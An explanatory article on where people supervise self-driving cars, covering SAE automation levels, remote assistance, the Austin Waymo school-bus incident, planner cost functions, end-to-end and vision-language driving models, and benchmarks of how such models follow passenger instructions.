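# Where human oversight enters the control loop of self-driving cars

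## What does a self-driving system do, and what is left to people?

A self-driving car has hardware and software, together called an automated driving system (ADS), that can do all the driving in at least some places and some weather. The most visible use of an ADS so far is the robotaxi, a taxi ordered through a phone app, with no one in the driver's seat. People still influence what such a car does. Some work in an office hundreds of miles away and answer queries the car sends, and others wrote its software or its permit long before the trip. In ordinary cars with less capable software, a driver still has to watch the road.

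Waymo, the robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, operated in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Its fleet was estimated at roughly 4,000 cars (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 357,000 a week, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Among Chinese companies, Pony AI reported a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis in its quarterly results (*截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). Baidu's service Apollo Go had a footprint of 30 cities by October (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*), though that count probably includes cities where Baidu is only testing.

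### One ride and the people who can affect it

Suppose a passenger orders a robotaxi to the railway station. She chooses the destination and can change it on the way or end the ride early, but she does not steer. Halfway there, the car comes to a school bus stopped on the other side of the road with its red lights flashing. The ADS stops the car and sends a question about the bus to a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who gives the car information or advice while the ADS still does the driving.

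That remote assistant works for the service company or under contract to it. The service company runs the fleet and decides which streets it serves. The developer, which built the ADS, decided much earlier how the car should behave near a school bus. The service company and the developer can be separate firms, though Waymo is both. A police officer directing traffic may wave the car through a junction or hold it back, provided the software recognises the gesture. A regulator may have decided whether the car could carry passengers in the city at all, and can open an investigation if it drives badly.

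*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12, 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students with its lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, without a crash.

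Waymo and its regulator had already dealt with this sort of error before that morning. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, had opened an evaluation of similar incidents in October 2025, and in December Waymo had notified it of a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. So at least three groups, the developer, the regulator and the remote assistants, influenced how a car with no one inside behaved at that bus, though only the remote assistant was dealing with it at the time.

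### Three layers of driving

These people affect different parts of the job. The usual names for those parts come from the Dutch psychologist John Michon, who in 1985 reviewed the models of driver behaviour that researchers had built over the previous two decades. Michon complained that they had hardly noticed the cognitive revolution in psychology. Drivers have purposes and make plans, and a model that treats them only as a mechanism for keeping a car in its lane leaves most of that out. Michon divided driving into three layers.

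At the strategic layer, the driver plans the trip, deciding where to go, which route to take, and how much time and money to spend. These decisions take minutes or longer, and the driver can make many of them before starting the engine. At the tactical layer, the driver has seconds to choose manoeuvres, such as changing lane, turning at a junction, overtaking, or accepting a gap in traffic. The operational layer, which some researchers call the control layer, consists of the small, mostly automatic actions that make up a manoeuvre, such as turning the wheel a little, easing off the accelerator, or pressing the brake. These actions follow one another within fractions of a second.

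Each layer sets the work of the one below it. A decision to drive to the station leads to a left turn, and the left turn leads to a certain movement of the wheel. Lower layers also affect higher ones, since a driver who finds the turning closed has to choose another route. In Austin, travelling along East Oltorf Street was strategic, stopping for the bus and staying stopped was tactical, and the pressure on the brakes was operational. The remote assistant's reply concerned a fact about the scene, but its effect was tactical because whether the car should wait depended on that fact. No one in Michigan operated the brakes, which would have been remote driving, a different activity with its own technical demands.

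The engineering standards use Michon's layers to define what an automated system has to take over. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, uses the term dynamic driving task for all the real-time operational and tactical work of driving in traffic. It covers steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, recognising and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes the strategic layer, so a car can perform the whole dynamic driving task without choosing its destination.

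People and software share the strategic layer. In a robotaxi, the passenger chooses a destination within an area set by the service company, and software normally works out the route. Like the route planning of a satellite navigator in an ordinary car, this is strategic work that falls outside the standard's definition.

### The system, its limits and how it stops

The definitions that engineers and many lawmakers use come from J3016, which SAE first issued in 2014. It defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. Many cars brake by themselves to avoid a collision and then return control to the driver, but that alone does not give them an ADS, because the braking is not sustained. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the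 current text of J3016, allows for such crash-avoidance features in vehicles at any level of automation. In a car with an ADS, avoiding crashes is part of the system's job.

Hardly any ADS can drive everywhere. An ADS's operational design domain is the set of conditions its developer designed it for, such as particular streets, speeds, kinds of weather, times of day or types of road. A system that performs well on dry city streets may not be designed for a snowy mountain pass.

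People also restrict cars for reasons other than their design. Hubbard describes how Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months in 2026 and resumed it at the end of July, restoring access gradually. A German news item, *Alphabet setzt den Betrieb von fahrerlosen Autos der Tochter Waymo auf Autobahnen* (2026), reported another suspension in November. Such a pause narrows the operational design domain if the developer has concluded that the ADS is not fit for freeways. If the service company is only being cautious, the domain may be unchanged and the company is using less of it. Regulators also limit where the cars can operate. In mid-August the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento and San Diego and across the Bay Area and Los Angeles. All three kinds of limit have the same effect on a passenger who can't get a car, but the developer,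 the service company and the regulator each set their own and can change it.

Fallback is the response when a car reaches the edge of its domain or something in it breaks. A person may perform it by taking over the driving or stopping the car, or the ADS may stop the car itself. The resulting stop is called the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a trip that cannot or should not continue. This state can be slightly less safe than its name suggests, because the car may stop on a hard shoulder or, if nothing better is possible, in its lane of travel, where other drivers have to get round it.

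A stop made in the ordinary course of driving does not count. When the Waymo car stopped for the school bus in Austin, it was obeying a traffic law and could have continued its trip as soon as the bus moved off.

### Who must respond when something goes wrong?

J3016 is best known for its levels of driving automation, which run from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). The levels mostly describe how the work of driving is divided between the person and the system. People often read them as marks for quality, but a Level 3 car does not necessarily drive better than a Level 2 car. The three levels that matter most here can be told apart by who has to respond if something goes wrong.

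At Level 2, the car controls both its steering and its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. If a large piece of tyre is lying in a motorway lane, she has to notice it and act, and she cannot count on a warning. The software helps her drive, but she remains responsible for the rest of the task even if she has hardly moved the wheel for an hour.

At Level 3 an ADS does all the driving within its domain, so it must deal with the tyre. If heavy rain begins and the system's domain excludes it, the ADS issues a request to intervene, and a person, whom SAE calls the fallback-ready user, has to take over. She may look away from the road, which a Level 2 driver may not, but she may not fall asleep or climb into the back seat, because the design relies on her to respond to the request.

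At Level 4, the ADS also handles the rain. If it can no longer drive, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition without relying on anyone inside, so the driver's seat can be empty. Level 5 works the same way, but without the limits of an operational design domain.

The scale has two dividing lines. The first, between Levels 2 and 3, separates technologies that require human supervision from those that do not. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, described an earlier SAE chart that marked this division in blue and green. The second, between Levels 3 and 4, has given readers more trouble. It concerns whether the design depends on a person for fallback. A Level 3 car may still be able to stop itself in some circumstances if its user fails to respond, and a Level 4 car may still have someone in the driver's seat. GlobalSpec, an engineering information site, listed the role of the fallback-ready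 user among the points that SAE clarified in its last revision.

That revision dates from April 30, 2021. It replaced a June 2018 version and kept the six levels, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021). SAE worked on it with the International Organization for Standardization. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists new terms for remote support and the clearer boundary between Levels 3 and 4 among the main changes. No later version appears to have replaced it, and the NTSB was still citing the 2021 text in March 2026. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how the standard began by setting a common technical vocabulary and gradually expanded to recognise human roles.

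A level describes what the developer designed a system to do. SAE does not test cars and award levels, which may be why the NTSB wrote that Waymo "refers to" its system as Level 4. A Level 4 car can also still get human help. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's remote staff assisted its California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times for every hundred rides. J3016 allows this at Level 4 because remote assistance is advice that helps a trip continue, and the ADS should be able to stop safely without it. The distinction between helping a trip continue and keeping it safe looks less clear in the Austin incident, where nobody had to rescue the car but it made an illegal pass after receiving a person's answer.

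### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes a person's role in a particular decision. In control engineering, a "loop" is the cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, decides, acts, and senses the result before deciding again.

A person is in the loop if the system waits for them before acting. They are on the loop if the system acts without waiting, but they watch and can intervene. Otherwise, they are out of the loop. A Level 2 driver who is watching the car's steering is on the loop, and so is a safety driver, an employee who sits in a car with an ADS under test and takes over if needed. A passenger reading in the back of a robotaxi is out of the loop.

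Whether a person is in the loop can change from one decision to the next, even for the same person in the same minute. In Austin, the remote assistant seems to have been in the loop on whether the car should keep waiting, since by the NTSB's account it set off after the assistant replied. The assistant was out of the loop on how the car steered once it was moving, and may not have been looking at that car at all before the prompt arrived. Describing the whole vehicle as "human in the loop" would hide most of these differences.

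Companies and lawmakers use these phrases loosely. A company may say its service has humans in the loop because it staffs a remote assistance desk, whether or not the cars wait for an answer from it. A law may require human "oversight" or "monitoring" without specifying whether a person must approve an action beforehand or only be able to stop it. The exact requirements depend on the text of each country's law. Specialists also disagree about the terms. Researchers who study drivers often reserve "in the loop" for someone who is physically controlling the car and watching the road, and use "on the loop" for someone who is only watching. By that definition, the remote assistant in Michigan was never in the loop, even though the car drove past the bus after the assistant answered "No".

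## How does a passenger's request become steering and braking?

The passenger going to the railway station chooses only her destination, and software makes the thousands of smaller decisions needed to get her there. It works down through Michon's three layers, from planning the route to controlling the wheels. The software may plan the route only once per ride, but it computes a new trajectory about ten times a second. A trajectory is the path the car will follow over the next few seconds, with a speed at each point.

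The table lists the steps in a conventional system. Companies seldom publish their update rates, so the figures for the driving steps are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Step | Input | Output | Typical update rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Taps or typing in an app | A destination | Once, plus any edits |
| Service-area check | Destination, map of the area served | Yes or no | Once per request or edit |
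| Pick-up and drop-off points | Addresses, map of stopping places, rider's settings | Two exact spots at the kerb | Once, with small adjustments on arrival |
| Route | The two spots, road map | A sequence of roads and turns | Before the trip, then whenever something changes |
| Perception | Camera, radar and often lidar data | Objects, lanes and signals, with positions and speeds | 10 to 40 times a second |
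| Prediction | Those objects, the map | Likely movements of other road users | About 10 times a second |
| Tactical choice | Route, predictions, traffic rules | A manoeuvre, such as waiting or passing | Reviewed about 10 times a second |
| Trajectory | Manoeuvre, predictions, car's own motion | A path with a speed at each point | About 10 times a second |
| Control | Trajectory, car's actual position and speed | Steering angle, acceleration or braking | Tens of times a second, sometimes 100 |

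### From an address to a route

Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes the usual way to request a ride, in this case in the company's two-seat robotaxi. The rider enters a destination inside the service area shown in the app, checks the estimated fare and waiting time, and confirms. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also takes orders by app, but its *Rider Manual* (2025) tells riders in Foster City and Las Vegas to go to a pick-up point, where a staff member sets up the ride.

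The service-area check either accepts or rejects a destination. If the station is one street beyond the boundary, the car won't go there, even if the passenger is in a hurry, and the passenger has to choose another destination or another taxi.

The car also needs a particular stretch of kerb to stop at, which an address doesn't specify. The software picks one, and the passenger can influence the choice a little. Waymo's *Accessibility features* lists a "Minimize walking time" setting that affects where the car pulls up. Waymo's *At a glance* says that on a trip with a stop in the middle, the app sometimes offers other nearby spots for the second pick-up.

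According to Waymo, the car then plans its route before the trip starts, using maps of road profiles, traffic lights and other fixed features, and the rider's phone shows the route as a blue line. The car may leave that route if it reaches a situation that is difficult to get through, so the trip can be somewhat longer than first shown.

### From the route to the wheels

Suppose a delivery van is double-parked in the car's lane two streets from the station. The route goes straight on and doesn't account for the van. From here on, the ADS performs the dynamic driving task.

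The car first has to work out what is around it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one component combines data over time from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. This component produces a list of objects along with embeddings, strings of numbers that hold information the list leaves out. A second component, for unusual scenes, is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, which Waymo developed with the help of Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lane beside it may be physically clear, and a system that checked only for free space could drive past the flames. The vision-language model can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another street. A third component, the World Decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road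 users will do and to generate trajectories.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as good at high-level reasoning but too slow for real-time control and lacking in spatial awareness. A faster component therefore handles the moment-to-moment driving, and the vision-language model gives it hints.

Perception might detect the stationary van with its hazard lights on and an oncoming car some way off. Prediction might estimate that the van will probably stay put for another half minute and that the oncoming car will have passed in four seconds. The tactical choice is then whether to wait behind the van or pull out and pass it.

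To carry out a passenger's request, the car needs a trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chip company NVIDIA on a driving model it tested on city roads, gives some of the firmest public figures on this step. Each trajectory has 64 points a tenth of a second apart, covering a little over six seconds, and each point gives a position and a heading. The model computes an acceleration and a curvature for each point and derives the positions from those, which keeps it from proposing movements that no car could make. The whole process took 99 milliseconds on the test vehicle.

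At 50 km/h a car covers about 1.4 metres in that time. If the software starts a new plan as soon as it finishes the last, the car follows only the first metre or two of each plan. A plan to pass the van therefore doesn't commit the car to passing it. If the oncoming driver speeds up, the next plan can have the car brake and move back into its lane.

The last step turns the trajectory into commands. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a research model built with help from the Lingo team at the British developer Wayve, outputs two sets of points for this. One set marks where the car should be every quarter of a second, which gives a target speed. The other marks the path at one-metre intervals, which gives a target steering angle. Two controllers then compare these targets with what the car is doing and correct the difference. If the car has drifted to the left of its path, the steering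 controller turns the wheel slightly to the right, taking into account how long the error has lasted and how quickly it is changing. An earlier version with only the timed points steered badly in turns and when swerving around obstacles. Adding path points helped, partly because they still describe a path when the car is standing still and the timed points all fall in one place.

### How a planner chooses

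The interesting decision, and the one people are likely to argue about, is whether to wait or pass. In a conventional planner, software generates a number of candidate trajectories and gives each a cost using a formula called the objective function. A simple version is:

J = w1 · delay + w2 · discomfort + w3 · risk

The planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest J, subject to hard constraints, which no trajectory may break. The weights w1, w2 and w3 put different quantities on one scale so that the planner can compare, for example, ten seconds of waiting with a jolt of the brakes.

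In this invented example, delay is in seconds, discomfort is a score for swerving and hard braking, and risk is the estimated probability of a conflict, such as making an oncoming driver brake. Their weights are 1, 2 and 500, respectively. Waiting for the van means a delay of 40 seconds, no discomfort and a risk of 0.001. Passing it means a delay of 6 seconds, a discomfort of 2 and a risk of 0.02.

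- Waiting: 1 × 40 + 2 × 0 + 500 × 0.001 = 40.5
- Passing: 1 × 6 + 2 × 2 + 500 × 0.02 = 20

Passing costs about half as much, so the car pulls out. Now raise the weight on risk to 2,000 and leave everything else alone.

- Waiting: 1 × 40 + 2 × 0 + 2,000 × 0.001 = 42
- Passing: 1 × 6 + 2 × 2 + 2,000 × 0.02 = 50

This time the car waits, although the street, the van and the passenger's request are the same. The car's decision changes when the weight passes roughly 1,580. The passenger asked for the railway station and had no say in whether one percentage point of risk counted as much as five seconds of delay (the first setting) or twenty (the second). The developer normally picks such numbers long before anyone books a ride.

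Unlike a weight, a constraint rules out a trajectory whatever its cost. Suppose there is a third candidate, in which the car squeezes past the van at once with a cyclist close alongside. Its delay is 3, its discomfort 3 and its risk 0.015, so with the original weights its cost is 16.5, lower than that of either other candidate. If the planner has a minimum clearance to cyclists and this trajectory breaks it, the planner rejects the trajectory anyway. With only a weight on risk, however heavy, a long enough delay would eventually lead the planner to accept the risk.

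Because of that rigidity, the car will wait until the van moves if every way round it crosses a line that the car may not cross. This is one kind of situation in which a robotaxi may send a question to its remote staff.

The formula also depends heavily on the estimates that go into it. If a second oncoming car appears and the risk of passing rises to 0.1, the penalty for passing is 60 even with the lower weight, and the car stays where it is. But if perception misses the second car, the estimated risk stays at 0.02 and the planner selects the wrong trajectory. Adjusting the weights can't reliably fix this kind of error.

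### Modules, single networks and what remains explicit

The table at the start of this section describes a modular design. Engineers build perception, prediction and planning separately and decide by hand what each should pass to the next. The main advantage is that they can inspect what each part produced. After a strange manoeuvre, an engineer can see in the log that the planner scored waiting at 40.5 and passing at 20, or that the perception module did not detect the oncoming car.

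Hand-built interfaces lose information, though, and are hard to maintain. Waymo recalls that the industry once used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and detect traffic light changes, and calls the result "modular spaghetti". Waymo now prefers a few large models.

An end-to-end design goes further by training one neural network, or several jointly, to turn sensor data into motion. Tesla has taken this approach. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, gave a talk at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2025, and KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reported that the company's network takes in camera images, speed, navigation maps and sound and outputs control commands such as steering and acceleration. According to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of notes on the talk, seven cameras run at 36 frames a second, motion data arrive 100 times a second,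 and the network also receives the route for the next few miles. With 30 seconds of history, the network has to reduce around two billion units of input to two, the next steering value and the next acceleration. The notes list interpretability and safety guarantees among the main difficulties, which arise because the log may have no readable entry such as "waiting, 40.5" to show what the system decided.

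In a learned planner, the trade-off between delay and risk is set mostly during training. A network that learns by imitating recorded drives will tend to pass double-parked vans in the circumstances in which those drivers did, however they weighed delay against risk. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error in simulation, with rewards and penalties for what it does. Waymo trains partly in this way, using a separate AI model called the Critic to evaluate the driving for unsafe or unlawful behaviour, smoothness through turns and comfortable braking. These are roughly the terms of J again, but engineers now express their preferences through rewards and a choice of examples, and the finished network holds the result in a vast number of parameters that nobody reads one by one. An engineer can change w3 from 500 to 2,000 in a minute, whereas making a learned planner more cautious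 about vans usually takes another round of training, followed by tests to see whether it has become more timid about something else.

Vision-language-action models are end-to-end driving models built around a language model, and many can take a written instruction as an input. One of them, *Alpamayo-R1*, receives camera images, a record of the car's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a user's command. It writes a short explanation of what it is going to do and why, then produces a trajectory. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) notes that the model generates a single trajectory by default. In that setting, the car has no candidate trajectories to rank, and any ranking took place during training.

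The written explanations seem to help. *Alpamayo-R1* improved planning accuracy by up to 12% in difficult cases compared with a version that produced only trajectories, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA presents the explanations from a later model, Alpamayo 2 Super, as a way to find out whether a mistake began in perception, in reasoning or in the choice of action. However, they are weaker evidence than a planner's log, which records the numbers that determined the choice. The same model produces the explanation and then the trajectory, and the two need not match. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to bring them closer together and reported a 37% improvement in consistency, so they had not always matched before.

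Some developers have kept explicit checks around their learned planners. In Waymo's cars, a separate validation layer checks every trajectory the main model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV, the software behind a Level 2 system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, pairs an end-to-end network that does the core driving with a parallel "classical" safety stack that NVIDIA says adds redundancy and guardrails. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes the same pairing for a car that Mercedes-Benz intends for future robotaxi services. It is less clear how Tesla checks its network's output before it reaches the wheels.

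Waymo uses this difference to argue against its competitors' systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that single end-to-end systems introduce risks because "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Waymo has spent more than 15 years on the expensive approach, so it has an interest in saying there is no cheap one. Its basic point still seems right, because if a network produces a dangerous trajectory one time in a million, something other than that network has to catch it.

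It is less clear how strict these hard limits are. Waymo says its validation layer is AI-based and uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so at least part of the check is learned too. A check can also only apply a rule to the system's representation of the scene, which may be wrong. A constraint on passing stopped school buses does not help much if, as in Austin, the software has just received the wrong answer about whether the constraint applies.

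### What the passenger can change during the ride

The passenger can't operate any of this machinery directly, but she can change the trip. In a Waymo she can add, delete or reorder stops, which may change the fare. She can also end the ride early by tapping "Pull over" in the app or on the in-car screen, and the car looks for a safe spot to stop. Waymo's *In-car features* describes settings for temperature, legroom and audio, and a button that connects her to support staff.

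Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. A rider can change the destination in the app, but Tesla's guide doesn't mention a way to add a stop. To end the ride, she can touch "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app, or press a physical Stop button between the ceiling lights, which Tesla reserves for emergencies. The Stop button immediately sends a request to pull over, rather than applying the brakes directly. It also ends the ride and connects her to support. The car still determines where it can stop safely, so stopping may take a while on a highway.

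A passenger in imminent danger can take the stronger step of pulling the door lever all the way up. This releases the door mechanically, and the car ends the trip and stops in its lane as soon as it safely can. At highway speed, though, the car may only start to pull over. Tesla warns that using these methods without immediate danger can cause an accident.

When a Zoox rider presses "Pull Over", a member of Zoox Support confirms the request with her over the car's audio system, and the car then pulls over at the first safe opportunity. The Emergency Call Button above the seats also connects to Zoox Support, not 911. Support staff can then request a pull-over, contact the emergency services, or do both. The 2025 manual describes no way for a rider to change the destination during the ride.

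These controls can fail at the simplest level. The Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* describes a video in which a Tesla robotaxi tried to drop its passenger 2.6 miles short of his destination and then circled a hotel five times. Support staff needed several minutes to resolve the problem, and asked the passenger whether he could change the destination on the main screen. The car had the wrong goal, though it was presumably steering and braking competently the whole time.

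Neither the Tesla guide nor the Zoox manual lists a control for driving style, and the Waymo preferences concern the cabin. A passenger who says she is in a hurry is asking, in terms of the formula, for a higher weight on delay. If that weight went from 1 to 2 in the cautious version of the van example, waiting would cost 82 and passing 56, so the car would pull out instead of waiting. A "hurry" button would let her save time by putting other people at greater risk, including the oncoming driver, who has not been asked. That may be one reason for leaving it out, though a company could offer a choice between gentle and brisk acceleration without changing the weight on risk.

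### Talking to the car

In August 2026 Waymo put Google's Gemini assistant into its purpose-built Ojai cars. After pressing an icon, a passenger can ask it to set the temperature to 65 degrees Fahrenheit or explain the history of a monument outside the window, but cannot use it to make the car change lanes. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) states that a passenger can request a pull-over by voice, but that Gemini otherwise controls no part of the car's movement or routing and has no access to real-time driving data.

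Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) slightly overstates the separation when it calls the assistant entirely independent of the driving system, because the assistant can pass on a request to pull over. This is a single, limited connection, and the passenger can make the same request with the button. The name Gemini also causes some confusion, because the vision-language model that helps a Waymo car deal with a burning vehicle was also trained using Gemini. That model does affect the driving, but it works from camera images, not from the passenger's conversation with the assistant.

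*Vision and Language* (2026), a paper on using language in driving safety and planning, notes that passengers say things like "right here" or "over there" without naming a lane or a landmark, and that speech recognition can mishear them without their noticing. The paper suggests treating an instruction as a soft constraint, which the planner tries to satisfy within the traffic rules and checks again as the scene changes. "Stop right here" would then mean stopping at the nearest lawful place.

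Researchers have nevertheless built models that take driving instructions, and *SimLingo* shows how to train one and why it is difficult. A model that learns only from recordings of good driving, with matching instructions written afterwards, can ignore the instructions. For example, if the picture already shows a car slowing for a red light, the instruction "slow down" adds no information. Renz and colleagues therefore took single moments from a driving simulator and generated several alternative instructions for each, such as "turn left", "speed up" and "drive towards the traffic cone", with a trajectory to match each instruction. Because the scene is the same for every instruction, the model can get all the trajectories right only by using the instructions.

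The success rate rose from 28.22% to 72.96% on instructions to speed up, slow down, reach a given speed, change lane or head for an object. The test took place in simulation and was open-loop, meaning that the researchers graded the predicted trajectory but the car did not drive it.

Some of the alternative instructions were deliberately dangerous, such as to drive onto the pavement, across a stop line or into another vehicle. The researchers labelled each instruction as safe or unsafe and trained the model in two modes. It should produce any requested trajectory when a flag is on, and reject unsafe requests when the flag is off. The 72.96% comes from the first mode, so it measures how well the model complies but not how reliably it refuses unsafe requests.

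In October 2026, *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tougher test. A model can appear to follow an instruction that it would have carried out anyway. For example, a car that always turns left at a certain junction will score full marks on "turn left". The paper therefore tests instructions in pairs. Each pair starts from an identical scene in which two different actions are both safe and possible, and the model passes only if it takes each action when asked to. The car that always turns left would score 50% if the instructions were marked separately, but it scores zero when they are marked as pairs.

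They ran six main models through 64 such pairs in the CARLA simulator, with three wordings of each instruction, so each model drove 384 times. The test was closed-loop, meaning the model's commands move the simulated car and change what the model sees next. LMDrive did best on single instructions, completing 12.24% of them, but it completed no pairs. Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to the NVIDIA model described above, and SimLingo did best on pairs, each completing two out of 192 (1.04%). In 93.2% of all successful drives, the same model failed the other half of the pair. No model completed both halves of any pair in all three wordings.

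Some of these models drive well. In a second set of tests, with scenes reconstructed from real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road and scored 97.17 out of 100 for progress along the intended path. But it completed no pairs. When the researchers gave it opposite instructions, its position differed by a median of only 15 centimetres, so the instructions had almost no effect on its driving.

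SimLingo's scores of 73% in one study and 7.81% on single instructions in the other are hard to compare. The first measures whether the model makes a plausible prediction on the kind of material it trained on. The second measures whether the car completes the task, such as parking within the lines of space B204 or staying within a speed band for a whole stretch of road, on maps that are mostly from outside its training. The second score is a better guide to whether the car will do what a passenger asks.

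You et al. also tested six requests that a car ought not to carry out as given. Two asked it to park in an occupied bay. The others asked it to overtake unsafely, follow another car at a gap of less than a second, drive at 14 metres a second or more despite a speed limit, and cut in dangerously. Alpamayo 1.5 carried out the forbidden action in two of the six cases and Impromptu-VLA in one. The other four models never did.

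Models that failed to obey a dangerous request did not always drive safely. SimLingo obeyed none of the six requests, yet the researchers counted none of its six drives as safe. LMDrive did best, with five safe drives and two proper refusals, but six cases are very few, and a model that fails to carry out seven-eighths of ordinary requests will fail to carry out many dangerous ones for the same reason. In four of the six cases, the right response was to fall back to something safe or to do a permissible version of what the passenger wanted. The six models made 24 attempts at this in total, and none succeeded. The models also drove without anything like Waymo's validation layer to stop a bad trajectory.

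## At which points can a person confirm, correct or stop the car?

A passenger can change where the car goes and ask it to pull over. Other people have more control over the driving itself, some long before the trip and some after it. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who studied how people supervise machines, made a list in *Automation* that helps to put these people in order. It gives the supervisor's jobs as planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience.

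The table roughly follows that order. The last column matters because people get distracted and networks fail, and the car can then do only what its developer designed it to do in that case.

| Point of entry | Who acts | Layer of driving | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and release | Developer, sometimes with a regulator's approval | All three | The car drives with the software it already has |
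| Dispatch | Passenger and service company | Strategic | The car stays parked |
| Continuous supervision | Driver at Level 2, or safety driver | Tactical and operational | The car carries on, and so does any mistake |
| Question from the car | Remote assistant | Mostly tactical | The car settles the question itself, keeps waiting or pulls over |
| Human proposal | Remote assistant | Tactical, sometimes strategic | The car follows its own plan or stays where it is |
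| Direct control | Person in the driver's seat, or remote driver | Operational | The car has to stop by itself, if it can |
| Stop command | Passenger, safety driver, police officer, or remote staff at some companies | Tactical | The trip continues |
| Review afterwards | Developer, service company, investigators, regulator | All three, on later trips | The same mistake can happen again |

In February 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies how people remotely assist their vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that it requires a truck to stay safe even if its remote assistant never answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional replied that if its remote staff can't resolve a problem, the robotaxi remains in a minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to it.

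People can also act on the fleet before any car has a problem. Zoox told the senator that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Limiting dispatch this way is meant to ensure that someone is free when a car requests help.

A car's question and a person's proposal are often part of the same exchange. When a Motional car encounters unusual traffic controls at a drop-off point, it stops and sends its remote assistant a plan. This is a confirmation request, which asks a person to verify what the car perceives or approve what it intends to do. The assistant can approve the plan or propose another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around the blockage. The automated driving system (ADS) then checks the surroundings again before the car moves.

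Sheridan's list assumes that a person does the monitoring. In most driverless services, the ADS now does it and determines when to alert a person to a problem. Waymo's remote assistants wait in a pool rather than watching a car or group of cars for signs of trouble. Each assistant answers one car's request, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool.

Review afterwards leads back to the first row of the table. May Mobility, another driverless company, looks for assistance sessions that its staff could have handled better and turns them into simulations for training. Motional can train its ADS on paths that its remote staff have reviewed. A remote assistant's choice may therefore affect how other cars drive months later, even without a request for help.

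### Consent and exception

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Engineers usually trace the ten-level scale of automation to this work. The scale runs from a machine that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores its supervisor. The most useful distinction for a self-driving car is between level 5, where the machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and level 6, where it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

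Researchers call the first arrangement, which puts the person in the loop, management by consent. The second, which puts the person on the loop, is a form of management by exception. If the person doesn't respond, the car goes ahead only under management by exception.

Under consent, a car behind a slow lorry on a motorway proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to press a button. If she is looking at a road sign, the car stays behind the lorry. Under exception, the car signals and changes lane after three seconds unless she cancels. If she is looking at the sign, the car changes lane even if it has failed to detect a motorcycle. Consent looks better here because staying behind the lorry delays her by only a minute. It would work less well if the lane ended in 200 metres, since the car would have to brake while it waited for her answer.

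Suppose a fallen tree blocks a city street and the only way past it uses the oncoming lane. Under consent, the car waits until a remote assistant approves the manoeuvre. If no assistant is free, the waiting car adds to the blockage. Under exception, the car would notify the remote assistants that it will cross the centre line in ten seconds, and it would cross if nobody replied, even if they were just too busy to answer. A developer could sensibly combine the two, letting the car turn round and take another street unless someone objects but requiring approval before it enters the oncoming lane.

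At May Mobility, remote assistants suggest or approve choices that may take the car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. The automated driving system (ADS) can still reject, adjust or delay what they suggest, so either the assistant or the software can block such a choice.

Waymo's arrangement fits neither label well. Its ADS may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and it keeps making decisions while the request is open. According to Waymo's reply to the senator, the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. Many of these requests are closer to asking for a second opinion than for permission, so counting them would overstate how often a person made a decision.

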